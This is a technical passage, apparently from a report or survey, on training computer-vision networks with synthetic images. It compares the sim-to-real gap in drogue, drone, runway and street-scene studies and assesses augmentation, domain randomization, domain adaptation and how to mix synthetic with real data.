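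DriveDreamer-RSI reports a larger gain. Its developers find the scenes where the current detector does worst, and a language model edits similar scenes from the training set by changing the weather or adding objects that the detector tends to miss. They train the detector on the resulting videos, then repeat the process with its new weak points. The detector reached 45.98 mAP on nuScenes, 4.09 points more than a "dataset-replay" baseline that used about twice as many synthetic frames. All the detectors trained for 24 epochs, so the baseline had more training steps, and longer training can't explain the gain.

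The choice of test scenes may explain some of the gain. In each round, Yao and colleagues targeted the 75 worst of the 150 validation scenes, and they measured the final score on the same 150. They never edited the validation scenes or trained on them, but they chose the new data to address weaknesses found there. The score therefore shows how well the method repairs known weaknesses, and the gain could be smaller on scenes not used to choose the data.

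## How much accuracy is lost between synthetic and real images

A network trained on synthetic images usually scores lower on real ones, a loss called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers compute the gap in two ways, and the results can differ in both size and sign.

### Two definitions of the gap

Rüter sets out both definitions. One compares a single network's scores on two sets of test images:

drop = score on synthetic test images − score on real test images

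The other compares two networks on the same real test images:

deficit = score after training on real images − score after training on synthetic images

The literature uses "sim-to-real gap" for two different quantities. The first is the drop in accuracy when a detector trained on synthetic images is tested on real images instead of synthetic ones. The second is the deficit, on real images, of a detector trained on synthetic images relative to one trained on real images. Rüter's detector for the refuelling drogue, trained on synthetic images, scored 90.7 mAP on synthetic test images and 80.9 on real ones, a drop of 9.8 points. In a later comparison, a detector of the same design scored 78.1 on real images after synthetic training and 64.3 after real training. The deficit was therefore −13.8 points, meaning that synthetic training gave the higher accuracy.

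Rüter mainly uses the drop in score from synthetic to real test images, which needs only one network and no real training images. Its weakness is that it depends on how hard the synthetic test images are. For the drone that photographs villages, these images came from the same virtual valley as the training images, so scores on them were high and the drops large. For the street scenes of Virtual KITTI, they came from a scene Rüter had kept out of training. Scores on them were lower, which made the drops smaller without making the networks any better on real streets.

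A network with a smaller drop can still be less accurate on real images. A drogue detector with a small backbone, MobileNetV3, scored 77.9 on synthetic images and 77.2 on real ones. It lost only 0.7 points, compared with 9.8 for the detector above, but it detected real drogues less accurately.

The deficit is more relevant to the developer's question of whether real training images would have worked better. It also accounts for the difficulty of the real test images, since both networks are tested on them. But it depends on the number and variety of the real training images. The two networks may also need different training settings, so a poor choice for one of them can be mistaken for an effect of the data.

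### Drogue detection

For the drogue, Rüter had labelled video from five refuelling approaches. The shortest approach provided 414 training images and 104 for validation (checking progress during training), and the other four provided 4,969 test images. The video ran at 25 frames a second, so if Rüter kept every frame, the 518 images from the shortest approach cover about 21 seconds of flight.

The detector was a Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. Its backbone was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.

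| Training images | mAP on real test images |
|---|---|
| 414 real | 64.3 |
| 8,000 synthetic | 78.1 |
| 8,000 synthetic, with motion blur added during training | 82.6 |

Much of the advantage probably came from the wider range of drogue positions in the synthetic images, described earlier.

### Segmentation from a low-flying drone

The drone comparison had the opposite result. It used Ruralscapes, the collection of real aerial videos that Rüter's group had imitated with its virtual valley. The real training set had 652 images from 13 videos, and the test set had 311 images from seven others. Volunteers took an average of 45 minutes to label each image, or about 490 hours for the real training set. The synthetic training set had 1,569 images. The network combined a ResNet-50 backbone with UPerNet, a segmentation architecture.

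| Class | 652 real images | 1,569 synthetic images | Synthetic, with contrast augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 78.4 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Car | 35.2 | 22.0 | 25.4 |
| Greenery | 86.9 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| Person | 58.4 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Road | 56.1 | 25.0 | 30.1 |
| Background | 86.8 | 74.8 | 74.1 |
| Mean (mIoU) | 67.0 | 49.5 | 51.6 |

Training on synthetic images instead of real ones lowered the average score by 17.5 points, or by 15.4 with the contrast augmentation, which evens out contrast within small areas of the image. The person and road classes, which matter most to a drone looking for an emergency landing site, both lost more than the average. Without the augmentation, the person score was 20.4 points lower and the road score 31.1.

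A network can have a low person score without missing anyone. Suppose a person covers 4 by 10 pixels and the label extends one pixel too far on every side. A network that marked exactly the right 40 pixels would have an IoU of 40/72, or 0.56. Rüter argues that an aircraft's network mainly needs to detect that somebody is there, and that a few missing pixels matter little. That is reasonable, but IoU does not distinguish a rough outline from a missed person. A count of the people missed entirely would be more useful for a safety case.

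### Why the two comparisons point in opposite directions

At refuelling altitude there are few objects in view besides the drogue and hardly any shadows, so a program can sample most of what the camera might see. A village has far more kinds of objects and arrangements than anyone can model, and the virtual valley lacked some of them, such as construction vehicles.

The real training sets also differed. The drogue detector learned from a single approach, while the drone network learned from 13 videos. There were about 19 synthetic images per real image for the drogue and 2.4 for the drone.

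The differences in label style described earlier affected only the drone results. The same group of volunteers labelled the real training and test images, so the network trained on real images could learn the volunteers' coarse outlines. The networks trained on synthetic images produced finer outlines and scored lower as a result.

Rüter attributes most of the accuracy gap between synthetic and real training data on drone images to label style, ambiguous labels and the similarity between the real training and test images. Rüter doesn't measure how much each contributed, and they probably don't explain the whole gap. In one example image, the network trained on synthetic images without augmentation missed the street entirely, which differences in labelling can't explain.

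The two comparisons cannot show whether the subject, the amount of data or the labels mattered most, because all three changed at once. Training the drone network on smaller and smaller subsets of the real images would show how many it takes to outperform the synthetic ones.

### Advantages on both sides

The comparisons favoured the synthetic-trained networks in one way. Rüter chose those networks' backbones, training settings and augmentations largely by their scores on the real test images, then reported scores on the same images. Rüter found the drogue detector by searching through 144 variants, and motion blur was the best of 25 augmentations. The real-trained detector was trained three times with settings chosen for synthetic images, and Rüter did not search for an augmentation that would help it.

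Picking the best of many results inflates the score. If 25 augmentations were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected best score would be about 2 points above the average. The contrast augmentation raised the drone network's score by 2.1 points, so chance could account for much of that gain. On the street scenes, the same augmentation lowered the same network's score by 13%.

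This explanation alone can't account for the drogue detector's 13.8-point lead, although the lead does depend on the backbone. Without augmentation, a detector trained on synthetic images scored 76.7 with MobileNetV3 but only 52.4 with VGG-16, an older backbone. Rüter didn't train those two designs on the real images, so the gap between synthetic and real training is unknown for both.

The real-trained networks also had an advantage because their training images resembled the test images. The drone often flew along the same main road, so some training images show nearly the same view as test images. The real-trained network traced the river and the street in one test image almost perfectly, and Rüter suspects that it had partly memorised the place. Its lead would probably be smaller on a village it had never seen. The real training images of the drogue also showed the same type of aircraft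 through the same camera as the test images, but the detector trained on them still did worse than the one trained on synthetic images.

The synthetic-trained networks also used some real images. Their training started from weights that other developers had obtained on large collections of labelled photographs, which is common practice. Rüter also used real validation images to decide which stage of training to keep. A team with no real images would have to make that choice using synthetic ones.

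### Runways by day and night

The runway study by Chigot and colleagues is a useful check because its real test images came from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The researchers trained a Faster R-CNN, again with ResNet-50, on the 1,000 real daytime images described earlier, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, or on both. In one version of the simulated set, half the images were night scenes. The table gives COCO's stricter AP.

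| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day only | 59.0 | not reported |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real, plus simulated day | 65.3 | not reported |
| Real, plus simulated day and night | 66.8 | 43.4 |

On daytime images, training on simulated images gave almost the same score as training on real ones, with ten simulated images for every real image. The simulated set was again more varied, covering about ten times as many airports. Training on both raised the score by more than 6 points, so each kind of image apparently supplied something the other lacked.

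At night, the simulated images made a much greater difference. They raised the score from 15.2 to about 43, although the detector was trained without any real images of runways at night. Adding the real daytime images barely raised the score further. The accuracy lost by training on simulated rather than real night images is unknown, because there were no real night images to train a second detector for comparison.

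Chigot and colleagues also tried a method that trains the network to represent real and simulated runways similarly. With night scenes in the simulated set, it gave the best scores in the study, 67.5 by day and 43.8 at night. Each test set had only 200 images, and images from the same airport look similar, so leads of less than a point over plain mixing may be due to chance.

Consistent with these results, Hofmeijer and colleagues report in their 2026 survey of object detection that detectors often lose substantial accuracy between synthetic and real images, and that varied synthetic images helped more than realistic ones in several studies. Adding even a few real images can help a great deal. One group improved recognition of military vehicle types by adding a limited number of real photographs to a simulated set.

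Nobody has fully explained why so few real images are enough. One possibility is that a network trained on synthetic images learns shortcuts, such as identifying a class by a rendering flaw that happens to appear with it, and that real images reveal these shortcuts to be unreliable. Hofmeijer and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. A few real images might be enough to correct those combinations, while relearning the simple features would take many more.

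### What 1,700 trained networks showed

Rüter trained more than 1,700 variants on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. Rüter used 522 of these to compare backbones, architectures and training settings, and the rest to compare augmentations.

In all three tasks, networks that scored higher on synthetic images tended to score higher on real ones, but the link was much weaker in complicated scenes. The table uses a straight line fitted to the results to show how many more points networks scored on real images for every 10 more points on synthetic images. The last two columns give the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy, using the best variant of each network.

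| Task | Gain on real images | Spread of drops across backbones | Spread of drops across architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drogue detection | 8.4 | 17.3 | 3.5 |
| Street segmentation | 5.4 | 15.1 | 8.6 |
| Drone segmentation | 2.3 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

The link between synthetic and real scores is so weak that choosing a drone network by its synthetic score would be close to guesswork. A network with a Twins-SVT-B backbone scored 82.0 mIoU on synthetic village images and 35.1 on real ones. One with a ResNet-50 backbone scored lower on the synthetic images (77.2) but higher on the real ones (46.2).

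Rüter concludes that the backbone affects generalisation much more than the architecture around it. The drops in accuracy from synthetic to real images support this in every task. For the drogue, however, the best score on real images varied more across architectures (64.9 to 80.9) than across backbones (70.5 to 80.9). One weak architecture, SSD, accounts for most of the variation across architectures, and the other three were within 3.7 points of one another. The choice of architecture therefore still matters, but avoiding a poor one may be enough.

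Differences were much larger in a test on near-infrared driving images. In *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), three segmentation networks trained on images from *Grand Theft Auto V* scored 22.0, 27.8 and 59.1 mIoU on real images of the scene outside the car. These networks probably also differed in their backbones, so the result doesn't contradict Rüter's, but it shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of network.

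Newer backbones were not reliably better. ResNet, from 2015, gave the best results for the drogue and the drone. For street scenes, the best network used Swin-B, a transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to one another. It scored 58.0, against 54.5 for the best ResNet. Rüter had expected more from transformers because earlier studies found that they rely more on shape than convolutional networks do, and game engines tend to get shape right.

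For the drone, much of the transformers' disadvantage comes from the person class. All three sizes of Swin had an IoU of 0.0 for people in the real images, a failure that can't be seen from the mean IoU (mIoU) alone. Swin-B was slightly better than ResNet-50 at buildings, with an IoU of 63.6 against 60.9, but its mIoU was 10.3 points lower. The person class accounts for 6.3 of those points.

The size of the training set may explain the disagreement over transformers. Rüter's synthetic sets for segmentation had fewer than 2,000 images each, and transformers usually need a lot of data. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found transformers more robust to unfamiliar images than convolutional networks. They also describe ViTDet, a transformer-based detector that did well on such images after pretraining on a massive dataset but much worse after training on smaller ones. DETR,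 another transformer-based detector, did comparatively badly.

Larger networks brought little benefit on the simple task. For the drogue, ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers scored 80.0, 80.9 and 80.9 on real images. MobileNetV3 came within 4 points of them with less than half as many weights as ResNet-50. In segmentation, Swin's scores rose with network size, from 53.1 to 57.5 to 58.0 on streets and from 35.6 to 38.2 to 39.2 on villages. In other families, scores did not rise as clearly with size.

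Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. When Rüter later trained the middle-sized Swin on the street images three more times with the same settings, the best new run scored 61.2, up from 57.5 in the original run. For ResNet-50 on the village images, the best of three new runs scored 49.5, up from 46.2. A lead of 2 or 3 points from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one backbone is better than another.

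### From game images to real streets

Driving has the longest record of such tests, because researchers have trained on the same game images for a decade. Richter's group published its labelled images from *Grand Theft Auto V* in 2016. According to Rüter, the group found that training on these plus a third of the available real images gave about the same accuracy as training on all the real images. In the same year, Ros and colleagues released SYNTHIA, a set of street scenes made with the Unity game engine. They reported that a network trained only on synthetic images did nearly as well as one trained on real images. Rüter points out that the real training set had only 200 to 300 images, so the small gap may be due more to the lack of real data than to the quality of the synthetic data.

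Early networks trained only on game images did badly on real ones. The usual test is Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities and labelled with 19 classes. *Structured prototype regularization for synthetic-to-real driving scene parsing* (2026) reports an mIoU of 37.1 for an older network trained only on the game images, with scores of 53.8 for road, 44.1 for cars and 0.1 for trains.

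Scores have since almost doubled. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) presents SIFR, a method that scored 71.3 on Cityscapes after training on the 24,966 game images, the highest score in a comparison with 24 earlier methods. Of those methods, the best with a ResNet backbone scored 49.5. The largest increase came with methods that use backbones pretrained on huge collections of images, such as REIN (2024), which scored 66.4.

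Progress has since slowed. SIFR beat the best earlier method by 0.06 points on Cityscapes and by 0.13 on average over three real datasets. Bai and colleagues tuned some of SIFR's settings on two of those datasets, so such small leads are weak evidence that SIFR is better.

The pretrained backbones also change what the test measures. SIFR uses CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Bai and colleagues kept both fixed and trained only the parts that combine the backbones' features and assign a class to each pixel. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) explain in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* that such methods use the labelled synthetic images mainly to adapt what the backbone has already learned. Its ability to handle new kinds of image comes from the earlier training. The score of 71.3 therefore measures the result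 of using game images to adapt a network that had already learned from a vast number of real photographs.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk, who reviewed more than 40 methods for transferring from synthetic to real street images, also warn that some methods use extra real images during training, for example to make the game images look more like photographs. This is practical, but it gives those methods an advantage over ones that use only synthetic images, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

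### The loss between two real datasets

The deficit applies when the real training images come from the place where the network will be used. Often they come from somewhere else, which also lowers accuracy. Rüter cites two cases in which synthetic images did at least as well as real images from elsewhere. In 2017, Johnson-Roberson's group found that a vehicle detector trained on its synthetic images did better on KITTI, a dataset of real images, than one trained on Cityscapes, another real dataset. In 2021, Konen and Hecking trained one detector on simulated aerial images and another on a real aerial dataset. The detector trained on simulated images did slightly better on real images from a different region.

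Bai and colleagues collected figures that allow a similar comparison for segmentation. They list results for the same methods after training on game images and after training on the 2,975 real training images of Cityscapes. The test images came from two other real datasets: BDD100K, recorded in the United States, and Mapillary, which has street scenes from around the world. RobustNet is a 2021 method with a ResNet backbone.

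| Method | Test images | Trained on game images | Trained on Cityscapes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | BDD100K | 35.2 | 50.7 | 15.5 |
| RobustNet (2021) | Mapillary | 40.3 | 58.6 | 18.3 |
| REIN (2024) | BDD100K | 60.4 | 63.5 | 3.1 |
| REIN (2024) | Mapillary | 66.1 | 74.0 | 7.9 |
| SIFR (2026) | BDD100K | 62.5 | 67.6 | 5.1 |
| SIFR (2026) | Mapillary | 72.0 | 78.5 | 6.5 |

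In 2021, training on game images instead of real images from other cities lowered accuracy by more than 15 points. With large pretrained backbones, the loss is 3 to 8 points. The game set is about eight times as large as the Cityscapes training set, so the smaller loss does not mean that a game image is nearly as useful as a real one. But game images are much cheaper to label.

A change in lighting can reduce accuracy more than the change from game images to real ones. After training on Cityscapes, which shows streets by day in good weather, SIFR scored 83.7 on real images of fog, 75.3 on snow and 74.2 on rain, but only 57.9 on real images taken at night. The version trained on game images scored 71.3 on the daytime streets of Cityscapes. These test sets show different streets, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The runway study avoids that problem because its day and night test images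 came from the same eight airports. Its detector trained on real daytime images scored 43.4 points lower at night than by day.

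## Training methods that reduce the loss

Developers can recover part of the accuracy lost on real images by changing how the network trains, without modelling the world in more detail. Their options depend on whether they can train on at least a few labelled real images, only unlabelled ones, or none.

### Changing colours, contrast and sharpness

The easiest method is to augment the synthetic images during training by randomly changing their colours, contrast or sharpness. Rüter tested 25 such alterations one at a time on three drogue detectors and five segmentation networks, with each segmentation network trained separately for streets and for drone images. Each alteration was applied to an image with a probability of 50%, at the default strength of the Albumentations library. Rüter trained every variant three times, kept the best run, and compared its score on real images with that of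 the same network trained without the alteration. The table shows the median change in score for eight of the 25 alterations.

| Alteration | Streets | Drone | Drogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter (brightness, contrast, saturation and hue) | +6.0% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| RGB shift (a random amount added to each colour) | +3.5% | +5.7% | +0.9% |
| Motion blur | +2.7% | −1.6% | +5.8% |
| Median blur | +5.6% | −4.8% | +4.0% |
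| Local contrast (CLAHE) | −4.0% | +2.0% | −2.3% |
| Gaussian noise | +0.7% | −0.5% | +2.3% |
| Defocus | −5.3% | −9.9% | +3.6% |
| Glass blur (as if through textured glass) | −13.8% | −7.9% | −0.4% |

Colour jitter and RGB shift were the only alterations that raised the median on all three datasets. That alone could be luck, because 15 of the 25 alterations helped on streets, 7 on drone images and 18 on the drogue, so about three would help on all three datasets by chance if the results were unrelated. The size and consistency of the gains are better evidence that they help. Both alterations were among the best three on both segmentation datasets, and colour jitter improved 11 of the 13 trained combinations of network and dataset.

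The median can hide large losses in a single class. In drone images, RGB shift cut the IoU for people from 38.0 to 13.0 for the network with a ResNet-50 backbone, which had the best overall score without augmentation. With the larger ResNet-101, RGB shift raised the IoU for people from 12.2 to 33.2. Developers therefore have to check the classes that matter on the network they plan to deploy.

Blur seems to help when it imitates the real camera. The rendered drogue images were sharp, while the real drogue moves constantly and sometimes looks blurred. Most kinds of blur made detection worse on the drone images, probably because that camera was set up differently. The largest gain in all the tests was 36.1%, from zoom blur on the drogue detector with the old VGG-16 backbone. That detector still scored lower than the ResNet-50 version with no augmentation.

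Combining alterations that helped individually did not reliably work better than using one alone. Four colour alterations together raised the median drone score by 9.7%, more than any single alteration did, but they raised the streets median by only 3.5%, less than colour jitter alone. For the drogue, 18 alterations each raised the median when used alone, but together they lowered it by 4.7%. Using all 25 alterations lowered the median on every dataset, including by 17.1% on streets.

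Judging by Rüter's examples, one reason is that people in the street are hardly visible after several alterations in a row. The network also receives almost no clean images. If each alteration is applied with a probability of 50%, a quarter of the images stay as rendered with two alterations, but only about one in 260,000 with 18. Weaker settings might combine better, but the tests used only the defaults.

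### Simulating the lens and sensor

Sensor simulation adds a particular camera's imperfections to rendered images. The developer sets the strength of these imperfections using the camera's specifications or measurements. If either is available, the method needs no real training images.

Simulating a camera's physics differs from generic augmentation because the simulated effects follow known rules. Many lenses darken the corners of an image. In a simple lens, brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle from the centre, so a point 30 degrees off-centre is 56% as bright as it would be in the middle. Noise depends on brightness too. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Simulated noise should therefore be relatively stronger in shadows, and adding the same noise everywhere does not reproduce this relationship.

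Rüter reports that Carlson's group (2018) simulated coloured fringes, blur, exposure, noise and colour shift on Virtual KITTI and on images from *Grand Theft Auto V*. Each effect improved a detector's score on the real KITTI images, as did all of them combined. Saad and Schneider (2019) simulated darkened corners on Virtual KITTI and improved a car detector by more than 5%. Hagn and Grau (2021) chose the settings for lens effects automatically by minimising the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real images, which measures how far the values in one distribution must move to match the other. This method needs real images but not labels.

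Noise alone is enough to distinguish Virtual KITTI images from KITTI images, yet adding generic Gaussian noise raised Rüter's median street score by only 0.7%. Either the default noise was too unlike the camera's, or the networks hardly relied on the absence of noise. Sensor models also cannot supply content missing from a scene, such as pedestrians.

### Domain randomization

*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes augmentation, which changes a finished image, from domain randomization, which changes the simulator's settings before it renders. Moving a virtual lamp in the simulator also moves the shadows and reflections, which a colour filter cannot do.

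*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the idea a mathematical form. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and on irrelevant ones e, such as its texture. Training minimises the cost averaged over both:

average over e and x of cost(o(x, e), y)

If the label y does not depend on e, this encourages the network to ignore e in its predictions. The condition does not hold when e is the colour of a railway signal, for example, because the colour determines the label.

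Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether enough variation in the simulator would make a network treat the real world as one more variation. They trained networks to locate simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, on a table in front of a robot arm. The simulator gave every surface a random colour, colour gradient or chequered pattern, varied the lights and camera, and added up to ten distracting objects. The average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones. The networks had partly overfitted to the simulated images, but the error was small enough for the robot to grasp objects.

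*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to cars. Their program covered 36 car models with random photographs, scattered them in front of other photographs, and added floating cones, trees and other distractors. They compared training on 100,000 of these images with training on the 2,500 images of Virtual KITTI, which closely imitates the test scenes. On real KITTI images, a Faster R-CNN detector did slightly better after training on Virtual KITTI (79.7 against 78.1 AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5). Two other detectors did better after training on the randomized images, R-FCN with 71.5 against 64.6 and SSD with 46.3 against 36.1. Faster R-CNN also did better with the randomized images (83.7 against 79.7) when it started from weights trained on COCO.

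Tremblay and colleagues stopped training when the score on the test images stopped rising, so all these scores are somewhat inflated. Removing one kind of variation at a time is more informative. Keeping the lights fixed lowered the score by 6.1 points from a baseline of 73.7, and leaving out random textures lowered it by 4.7. Randomized training also produced more false detections when a detector had to find nearly every car. The researchers suspect that the random scenes lacked context, such as rows of parked cars.

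*A general approach to bridge the reality-gap* (2020) argues that domain randomization lengthens training and may make the task harder than necessary, because the network has to cope with arbitrary variation as well as the task. The survey *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) describes a move towards structured domain randomization, which varies the scene in ways that fit its context, for example by keeping cars on roads.

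### What current work randomizes

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, separated these choices more carefully. They rendered 4,000 images of 32 industrial parts, such as screws, washers and hose connectors, and tested on 508 real images containing 19,672 labelled objects. Their tool, SynthRender, lets the parts fall and settle under simulated gravity and keeps the camera at distances typical of the real set-up. Each result is the average of six training runs.

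| Shape of the 3D models | Surface | mAP at IoU 0.5, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled by hand | Random materials | 95.1 |
| Modelled by hand | Realistic materials chosen by hand | 92.5 |
| Reconstructed by Gaussian splatting | Random materials | 92.8 |
| Reconstructed by Gaussian splatting | Surface as scanned | 86.6 |

Random surfaces worked better than realistic ones in both comparisons. The scanned surfaces did worst, probably because they contained the light and shadows of the room where they were scanned. Background realism made almost no difference. A reconstruction of the real test environment gave 92.1, and random backgrounds gave 92.5.

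Realistic placement mattered more than any surface. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues removed one element at a time from the best configuration, the score fell most without simulated gravity, and random surfaces alone could not make up for it. Realistic camera distances probably helped too, because some parts differ only in size, and a small washer would look like a large one if the virtual camera came too close.

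With random surfaces, the detector confused fewer parts made of the same material, such as two kinds of steel screw, and missed fewer of the small steel balls, whose reflections are hard to render. But it mistook rubber rings for metal washers more often, because it had learned to rely less on material. Whether random surfaces are worth using therefore depends on which errors are dangerous.

### The dispute over unrealistic training images

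Domain randomization deliberately produces images from outside the operating space, whereas certification work in aviation centres on the operational design domain (ODD) and on training and evaluation data with the same distribution. Rüter therefore expects giving up photorealism to create certification hurdles for now, and proposes randomizing parameters within realistic ranges instead.

Drawing parameters from ranges much wider than the ODD allows also has a technical drawback, because the network then spends most of its training on conditions it will never encounter. Suppose a program draws five parameters independently, each from a range three times as wide as the ODD allows. Only (1/3)⁵ of the images, about 0.4%, then lie inside the ODD on all five parameters, which is about 410 of every 100,000.

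The argument for wider variation is that nobody knows the real ranges exactly, so a narrow range around a wrong estimate would miss the real values, while a wide one may still include them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes a compromise from robotics in which engineers first calibrate the simulator against the real system, then randomize around that calibration to cover the real variability.

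Measurements also support adding some unrealistic variation. Rüter's colour alterations raised accuracy even though they sometimes made the images less realistic. Rüter interprets this as domain randomization of colour, which stops the network from relying on colours that the game engine renders inaccurately. Random surfaces worked better than carefully chosen ones in the industrial tests for a similar reason.

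These results support wide variation in appearance but give little support for unrealistic geometry. Even Tobin and colleagues kept the virtual camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its approximate real position. A training set for a runway detector could reasonably keep the aircraft's position and the airport layout inside the ODD, and vary the colour of the grass and the texture of the asphalt more freely. The colour of the markings needs more care because it helps distinguish runways, which have white markings, from taxiways, which have yellow ones.

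That division would not settle the certification question, because purple grass is outside any ODD. The developer could argue that the unrealistic images are used only for training and that the evidence comes from test images that match the ODD. This argument is sound in engineering terms, but it conflicts with a rule that also covers training data. Until an authority accepts it, Rüter's realistic ranges are the safer plan, though they may reduce accuracy.

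### Using real images without labels

Image translation uses unlabelled photographs to make rendered images look more real. CycleGAN, a 2017 method, trains one network, G, to turn rendered images into photographic ones and another, F, to do the reverse. Two discriminators learn to distinguish the translated images from genuine ones, while G and F learn to produce images that the discriminators misclassify. No rendered image has a matching photograph, so training also penalises the difference between an image x and F(G(x)), the result of translating it and then translating it back. SimGAN, an earlier method that Araya-Martinez and colleagues describe, only refines rendered images, with a rule that preserves the information in the original.

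Translation works best when the two collections show similar content, because the discriminator classifies images as real or not partly by their content. If half the photographs show pedestrians and none of the rendered images do, G can make its output more convincing by adding pedestrians, which will have no labels. Rüter assumed that no real images were available for training, and therefore did not test translation.

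Domain adaptation leaves the images alone and changes the network's training. One approach matches features. A discriminator receives the backbone's features and learns to tell whether they came from a synthetic or a real image, while the backbone learns to make that difficult:

cost for the backbone = task cost on synthetic images − μ × discriminator's cost

The number μ sets how much weight the matching gets. The method reduces d, the divergence between the two distributions in the bound given earlier, but it may increase λ, the error of the best joint model. Suppose half the synthetic images show night and all the real ones show day. Perfect matching would require night features to look like day features, which could erase information the detector needs at night.

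In the runway study by Chigot and colleagues, feature matching improved on plain mixing by less than a point. Their training also included labelled real images, so the gain might be larger when the real images have no labels.

In self-training, another form of domain adaptation, a network trained on synthetic images labels the real ones. The program keeps only the confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, and continues training the network on them. To make this more stable, many systems use two copies of the network, a teacher that produces the labels and a student that learns from them. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, for example to 99.9% of their old value plus 0.1% of the student's.

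Self-training can reinforce a network's own mistakes. The Swin networks mentioned earlier recognised no people in real drone images, so they would label people as something else, and further training on those labels would strengthen the error that matters most. Before self-training, a developer should use a few labelled images to check that the network recognises every important class at least some of the time.

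### Adding labelled real images

A developer who has labelled real images can train on a mixture of real and synthetic images from the start, or train on synthetic images first and then fine-tune on real ones. Tremblay and colleagues trained a car detector on randomized synthetic images, then fine-tuned it on 6,000 real images at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. The detector reached 98.5 AP, 2.1 points more than training on the real images alone and 1.6 more than starting from Virtual KITTI.

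A handful of real images can already help. Araya-Martinez and colleagues added between one and ten to their 4,000 synthetic ones:

| Real images added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random surfaces | 95.1 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Realistic surfaces | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 |

The choice of surface made little difference once ten real images were available. Ten images is more labelled data here than it would be for runways, though. Many of the real images show one or two examples of each of the 32 parts, so a single image can supply up to 64 labelled objects, whereas a photograph of a landing approach usually supplies one runway.

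Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, argue that developers should ask which images a task needs before how to make more. They summarise two studies on defects in manufactured parts. In one, a program rendered scratches on a toy car. With only 10% of the real images, training on a mix of real and rendered images still worked well, while performance with real images alone had fallen sharply. With half of the real images, mixed training outperformed training on the full real set alone. Fine-tuning did best, but its lead over mixed training was only 0.8 to 1.6 points of mAP when all the real images were used.

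In the other study, a diffusion model adapted to a small set of labelled photographs added defects to images of clean surfaces. Replacing about half the real images in a training set of fixed size with generated ones lowered the score by at most 2 points. Adding generated images to the complete real set raised the scores of three detectors by 0.7 to 2.7 points for small pits in metal, but lowered the score by 0.5 points for scratches on phone screens, where the detector already scored 99.5 and had little room to improve.

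Earlier studies disagree on whether mixing or fine-tuning is better. Rüter cites Nowruzi's group (2019), which found fine-tuning better for object detection. However, fine-tuning can make a network forget what the second dataset lacks, and average scores may not reveal this. For example, a runway detector that trains on simulated night images and then only on real daytime ones may become worse at detecting runways at night. Keeping simulated night images in the mixture throughout is more cautious.

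### Why no single mixing ratio holds

According to Rüter, Krump's group (2019) detected vehicles from drones and got its best result when 20% of the images in the mixture were synthetic. Dieter's group (2023) detected drones and found that synthetic images plus 1% of the available real ones did about as well as all the real ones alone. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of the mixture and the second is a share of the available real images. One per cent of 100,000 real images is 1,000, more than twice as many as Rüter had for training the real drogue detector.

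Benkedadra and colleagues compared ratios of synthetic to real images more systematically, using the construction-site images described earlier. They kept the training set at 3,000 images and replaced a growing share of the real photographs with either images from the Unity game engine or diffusion images based on the photographs' edges. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 300 real images.

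| Share of real images replaced | Unity images | Diffusion images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 10% | 62.7 | 57.9 |
| 25% | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 33.5 | 49.4 |
| 75% | 19.9 | 49.7 |
| 90% | 19.9 | 45.7 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 38.5 |

Benkedadra and colleagues conclude that a small amount of synthetic data helps and a large amount harms, but their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Replacing 300 photographs with Unity images raised the score by 7.7 points, and replacing another 450 lowered it by 21.9. This reversal is strangely abrupt, and the researchers report no repeated runs that would show how much of it was due to chance. The rows for 75% and 90% Unity images are also almost identical on all five measures, which is so unlikely for two separately trained networks that one row may be a mistake.

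The experiment also lacks a control network trained only on the real images that remain as the Unity share grows. The fall could therefore come from bad synthetic images or from having fewer real ones. The scratch study included that control, and its synthetic images clearly helped when real ones were few.

The diffusion images worked better, but each copies the layout and label of one of the 3,000 photographs. A set with 90% diffusion images saves less than 90% of the labelling, because making those images requires labelled photographs.

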